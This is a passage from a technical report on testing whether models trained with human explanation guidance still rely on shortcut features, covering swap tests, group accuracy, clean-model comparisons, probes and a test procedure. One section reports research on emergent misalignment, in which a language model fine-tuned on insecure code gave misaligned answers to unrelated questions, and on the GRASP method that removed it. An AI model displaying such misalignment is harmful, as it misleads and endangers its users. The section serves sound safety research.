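| Accuracy by group | Accuracy where the feature agrees with the label, is absent, and contradicts it | The feature causes few extra errors | Reliance on inputs the model would get wrong anyway |
| Clean comparison | Difference from a model trained without the feature | The guided model performs as if the shortcut had never been in the data | Shortcuts that both models use |
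| Worst change | Largest effect of any change inside the mask | No change the search tried has much effect | Changes the search failed to find |
| Held-out attributions | Attribution on the feature, from a method not used in training | Weak evidence of lower reliance | Reliance the method cannot detect |
| Random-mask control | Gain from meaningless guidance | The content of the human guidance mattered | Whether the model still uses the feature |
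| Substitute shortcuts | Swap tests on other suspect features | Reliance has not moved to those features | Shortcuts nobody suspects |
| Probe or retrained last layer | How well a new classifier can predict from the model's activations | The new classifier cannot find the feature | Whether the model uses what is there |

### Swapping the feature

A swap test replaces the feature's value with a different one in each test input and measures how many predictions change. In Decoy-MNIST, this means repainting the swatch in one of the other nine shades. The test also works on unlabelled data from where the model will be used.

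Adebayo and colleagues added decoys to images and measured the share of predictions that switched to the decoy's class. They counted a model as relying on the decoy if this share was above 0.85, and as not relying on it if the share was below 0.1. Many guided models would probably fall between these limits, so reporting the share itself is more informative.

Counting changed predictions can miss smaller effects. If swapping the feature's value lowers the probability of the chosen class from 0.95 to 0.60, the prediction stays the same even though the model responds to the feature. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) therefore measured the change in probability.

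For squared error, *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) shows how much of a model's error comes from such changes. Let h be the model's output and h̄ its average over all values of the shortcut, with the core features held fixed. If the shortcut carries no further information about the label y where the model is used, then

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

The last term is the error that the shortcut adds. In the linear example at the start of the report, this term is b². It makes up 0.44 of the test error of 1.00 at λ = 0.1, and 0.03 of the error of 0.25 at λ = 1. Removing the decoy from the λ = 1 model would lower its error only to 0.22, whereas a model trained without the decoy reaches 0.20, because the decoy also kept the weight on the core feature too low. A swap test cannot detect this effect.

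The edit itself can also change predictions by making the input look unnatural, so the test needs a control edit, such as the random patch swaps DeGrave and colleagues used. Copying the feature from another real input usually looks more natural than deleting it.

### Accuracy where the feature misleads

If realistic edits are hard to make, researchers can sort existing test examples by whether the feature agrees with the label. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers. Suppose a word usually appears with the label "contradiction". The method takes examples that contain the word but have another label, and measures how often the model still predicts "contradiction". It then tests whether this rate is significantly higher than in examples without the word. This is only a screening step before the more laborious work of editing texts, since examples with and without the word may differ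 in other ways.

Kumar and colleagues combine group accuracy with a clean model, meaning one that does not use the feature. Their spuriousness score is

ψ = |1 − A / A_clean|

where A is the model's accuracy on examples in which the feature contradicts the label, and A_clean is the clean model's accuracy on the same examples. If these are 70% and 90%, ψ is 0.22. On synthetic sentences, where Kumar and colleagues could also edit the feature directly, ψ had a correlation of 0.83 with the change in probability. The absolute value hides the direction of the difference, however. A model that scores higher than the clean one on these examples may have learned to associate the feature with the opposite label, so A and A_clean should be reported too.

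### How often does the model follow the decoy?

A simple calculation turns accuracies into an estimate of reliance. Assume that a ten-class model follows the decoy on a share r of inputs and otherwise uses the digit, which it reads correctly with probability a. A random decoy indicates the right class one time in ten. Ross and colleagues measured 96% accuracy on plain digits and 55% with random swatches, so a is 0.96 and

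(1 − r) × 0.96 + r/10 = 0.55

which gives r = 0.41/0.86, or about 0.48. The table also shows a model that scores 95% with random swatches, one point below the plain-digit accuracy.

| Swatch at test | Expected accuracy | r = 0.48 | r = 0.012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the label | (1 − r)a + r | 97.9% | 96.0% |
| Random | (1 − r)a + r/10 | 55.0% | 95.0% |
| Contradicts the label | (1 − r)a | 50.2% | 94.9% |

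The difference between the top and bottom rows is r for any value of a. This difference is useful because a penalty can also make a model worse at classifying digits. Accuracy on random swatches alone doesn't show whether errors come from that or from reliance on the decoy.

A one-point shortfall corresponds to an r of about 1.2%. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of an accuracy near 95% is about 0.2 points, so a shortfall of this size is unlikely to be sampling noise. But the plain-digit accuracy is also an estimate, and both accuracies can change with the random seed, so a fair comparison needs several runs of each model.

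The mixture is an assumption. A real network can weigh the digit and the decoy together, and it may follow the decoy mainly when the digit is hard to read. The 2017 results show some sign of this. The network's training accuracy was 98% on plain digits, so the mixture predicts 99.0% with the swatches, but the actual figure was 99.6%.

The assumption matters little when the network relies heavily on the decoy, because r lies between 0.46 and 0.50 whether the network follows the decoy on all the digits it would misread or on none of them. It matters a great deal when reliance is light. A network that followed the decoy only on the 4% of digits it would otherwise misread would score 96.4% with random swatches, slightly more than on plain digits. Judged by accuracy alone, it would appear not to rely on the decoy at all, but a swap test would change 4% of its predictions.

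### A model trained without the feature

A clean model shows what accuracy is possible and how much a swap affects predictions when the model has not learned the shortcut. If the shortcut is a decoy added to images, researchers can train the clean model on the originals. For natural features, Kumar and colleagues trained on examples that all had the same value of the feature, such as hypotheses without negation words. The feature then cannot predict the label, but the training set is smaller. Training an ordinary model on a random sample of the same size would show how much the smaller training set lowers accuracy.

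The guided model's swap rate should match the clean model's, which is not necessarily zero. For example, the cross-counting network that Viviano and colleagues trained without the shortcut still had attributions on the box.

### The worst change inside the mask

A swap test covers only the values someone thought to try. A search can look for the change inside the mask that most harms the model's predictions. Heo and colleagues used such searches in training, and the same code can test a finished model by counting how many correct predictions the search can make wrong.

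A gradient search can fail without warning. In the flat-gradient example, a search that starts from a training image has no slope to follow, so the search should also start from random values. Heo and colleagues suspect that their search missed the worst changes, which would explain why the network they trained with it did so poorly once they painted over the patch. Interval bounds avoid this problem but are often too loose for a deep network. When the feature has few possible values, it is easiest to try them all. For ten shades and 10,000 images, this takes only 100,000 predictions.

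Altering the penalized feature can flip a model's prediction even if the model doesn't use that feature, because tiny, carefully chosen changes anywhere in an image can mislead many classifiers. Repeating the search for such changes in an equally large area elsewhere in the image, and on the clean model, shows how much of the effect is specific to the feature.

For photographs, Heo and colleagues used a measure called relative core sensitivity, which compares noise in the irrelevant region with noise in the relevant one. If the accuracies are P and Q and their average is m, the score is

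100 × (P − Q) / (2 × the smaller of m and 1 − m)

For example, accuracies of 90% and 60% give a score of 60. The gradient penalty raised the score from 47.9 to 52.5, but the penalized network was less accurate than the unguided one in a separate test with stronger noise in the irrelevant region. A relative score can improve while the model gets worse, so it should be reported with the two accuracies.

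### What attributions can add

Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution methods on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, to which they added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They compared each attribution map with an ideal map that highlighted only the added feature, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to zero for unrelated ones. On hand X-rays with the tag, input-gradient maps scored 0.65 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.56 for one that did not. On dog photographs with the tag, the scores were 0.71 and 0.76, so the model that did not use the tag appeared to rely on it more. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

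They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model. The median rating for the model that relied on an added feature was 4 without explanations and 3 with attribution maps, whether or not participants had been warned about such features. Participants clearly rejected the model only when they had been warned and were shown a different kind of explanation, which measures how much a concept chosen in advance affects the output.

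*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) introduces a common score for different types of explanation and concludes, more optimistically, that some types may detect unknown shortcuts.

More recent methods for models that combine images and text have similar problems. In *GridVQA-X*, Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) trained two models with the same architecture to answer questions such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" One model's training scenes included red squares on the wrong side of the circle, so it had to use position. In the other's, every red square was on the correct side, so counting red squares was enough.

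The second model correctly answered every question about the kind of scene it was trained on, but only 49% of questions about scenes with misplaced squares. It still got every question that did not involve position right, which is strong evidence that it had learned to count and ignore position.

Belsare and colleagues then checked whether explanation methods could distinguish the two models. With MultiViz, about 44% of the attribution fell on the relevant objects for both models. With MultiSHAP, the share was 69% for the shortcut model and 62% for the other. This measure is not ideal, because a model that counts red squares uses them, so a map that highlights them is correct for both models. Attribution on the blue circle and on the misplaced squares would be more informative. MultiSHAP also highlighted misplaced squares for the model that had learned to use position.

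Attributions are still useful for finding features to test. Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing them on inputs that contain the suspected feature, for the class linked to it. A swap test can then show whether the model relies on that feature. A low held-out attribution score is not enough to show that the model ignores the feature. In the film reviews with altered punctuation, guidance greatly changed the model's accuracy but hardly changed its held-out attributions.

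### Controls for the guidance

A random-mask control shows why a model improved, but not which features it relies on. In visual question answering, random cues raised accuracy as much as human cues. Also running the swap test on the control model would show whether human cues reduced reliance on the penalized feature more than random cues did, even if both led to the same accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues suggest another control, applying the method to a clean model, meaning one that doesn't use the feature. The model should still not use the feature afterward. In their experiments, one removal method, which trains a model to defeat a classifier that predicts the feature, made a clean model start using the feature. The equivalent control for ER is to train with the usual masks on data where the decoy is random. The penalty should then reduce accuracy only slightly and leave the swap rate near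 that of the clean model.

### Substitute shortcuts

A guided model may pass every test on the penalized feature because it now relies on another shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that real data contain several shortcuts and that any collection of edits covers only some of them. Li and colleagues showed that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on others, according to the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024).

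The linear example shows how this can happen when a second decoy also equals the label in training. Ordinary training from zero weights puts a weight of 0.5 on each decoy and none on the core feature. When both decoys are random at test time, the error is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. A penalty on the first decoy moves all the weight to the second without increasing training error. The model then passes a swap test on the first decoy, but its test error rises to 2.0.

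Researchers should list the other suspect features before training and run swap tests on them for both the unguided and the guided model. For skin lesions, the list should include rulers and dark corners as well as coloured patches. Testing on data from a new source can sometimes show that the list is incomplete, but not which feature is missing.

### Probes and retrained last layers

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a feature from a model's internal activations. For example, it might predict whether a hypothesis contains a negation word. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about negation, but the layers that produce the answer may not use it.

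A probe's accuracy may not show that the activations represent the feature itself. If negation and contradiction go together in 80% of examples, a probe that detects contradiction will be right about negation 80% of the time. Kumar and colleagues tried to remove negation from a natural language inference model and found that probe accuracy stopped falling at about the level this correlation predicts. Accuracy at that level doesn't show whether the feature is still there.

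There is also a proof that a probe can mix in task information even when the feature's own activations are enough for perfect accuracy. Suppose one activation is +1 or −1 depending on the feature, another is +1 or −1 depending on the task label, and the two always agree. A linear probe that uses only the first activation separates the two groups with a margin of 1. Using both equally widens the margin to 1.41, so training that maximizes the margin will use both.

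Some researchers delete the directions in the activations that a probe uses to detect the feature. If the model's accuracy on its main task falls, they conclude that it used the feature. Kumar and colleagues tried this on natural language inference models that did not rely on negation. Whenever negation was correlated with the label in the data used for the probe, repeated deletion reduced the models' accuracy to chance, which would have been wrongly taken as evidence that they relied on negation.

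Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed last-layer retraining in 2022. It keeps a network's earlier layers fixed and fits a new final layer, typically on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If accuracy on shifted data then improves, the earlier layers already contained core features that the old final layer had underused. *Peel, Don't Whack* notes that this method needs group labels for training or validation.

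Retraining the last layer on data that still contain the shortcut tests whether the shortcut is still available to the model. *BiasFlow* (2026) warns that a new final layer can use shortcut information that remains after some forms of regularization. A guided model could therefore pass a swap test but start using the shortcut again after fine-tuning on similar data. Availability is worth measuring, but it is a separate risk from current reliance.

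### When there is nothing to mask

Fine-tuned language models can pick up features that don't correspond to any specific part of the input. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to how the examples were made, because the instructions asked for hidden flaws, as if a malicious programmer had written the code. When Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but presented it as educational, the misalignment did not appear. This is a form of clean comparison, because it removes only the suspected feature from training and leaves the task unchanged.

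Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' method, GRASP, needs neither masks nor labels for the feature. It first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the dominant pattern in the change to each weight matrix, described by two unit vectors, u and v. It then discards this model and starts again, removing that pattern from every gradient g:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

Here ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of the pattern the gradient contains. In a coding model with 32 billion parameters, GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the gain in task performance. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. The method relies on the unwanted feature dominating the weight change. If the task dominates instead, GRASP would remove part of what the model is supposed to learn.

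GRASP is meant to stop fine-tuning from increasing a model's reliance on a feature, without erasing what the model had already learned about it. For example, a coding model may need to recognize malicious intent to review code. The right comparison is therefore with the model before fine-tuning, and a test that required the feature to have no effect would be too strict.

### Choosing settings without the shift

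Heo, Viviano, Friedrich and their colleagues all chose settings on data that already contained the shift. Someone facing an unknown shift has no such data, so the researchers' main results are best cases.

Using the test data to choose the best setting also exaggerates the gain when results are noisy. Suppose nine values of λ work equally well, and a researcher runs each with three seeds. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, as it did for unguided sentiment models on long film reviews, the best of the nine averages will be about 3.8 points too high by chance.

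Anyone with an exact mask can randomize the masked feature in a copy of the validation data and choose λ using that copy. This is a fair way to tune for a known feature, but the same edit could also produce training data, so the guided model should have to outperform a model trained on randomized copies. Without a usable edit, the options are to match the sizes of the two loss terms, as Ross and colleagues did, or to choose settings on ID data, as Ying and colleagues did. Reporting results tuned with and without shifted validation data would show how much a method depends on it.

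### A procedure

The tests work best in this order:

1. Before training, write down the penalized feature, the other suspect features and the edits that change each of them. Set aside shifted data that will play no part in choosing settings.
2. Train an unguided model, a clean model, a guided model and a random-mask control. Use several seeds for each, and put the same effort into tuning them.
3. Run the swap test on all four, along with a control edit of the same size elsewhere in the input.
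4. Measure accuracy where the feature agrees with the label, is absent, and contradicts it.
5. Search for the worst change inside the mask, and repeat the swap test for the other suspect features.
6. Use held-out attributions to look for features missing from the list, and test any new ones by swapping them.
7. If someone may fine-tune the model later, retrain its last layer on data with the shortcut and repeat the swap test.

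When the results conflict, the pattern often suggests what to check next.

| Result for the guided model | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Swap rate falls, but accuracy on shifted data does not rise | The model uses another shortcut, or the penalty damaged useful features | Swap the other suspect features and compare accuracy with the clean model |
| Accuracy matches the clean model, but the swap rate is higher | The feature decides mainly the hard cases | Run the swap test separately on inputs the clean model gets wrong |
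| Swap rate matches the clean model, but attribution on the feature is high | The attribution is a false alarm, or the edits missed some values | Compare attributions with the clean model's and search for a worse change |
| Swap rate and accuracy improve equally with random masks | The improvement does not depend on what people marked | Compare with simpler regularization, such as stronger weight decay |
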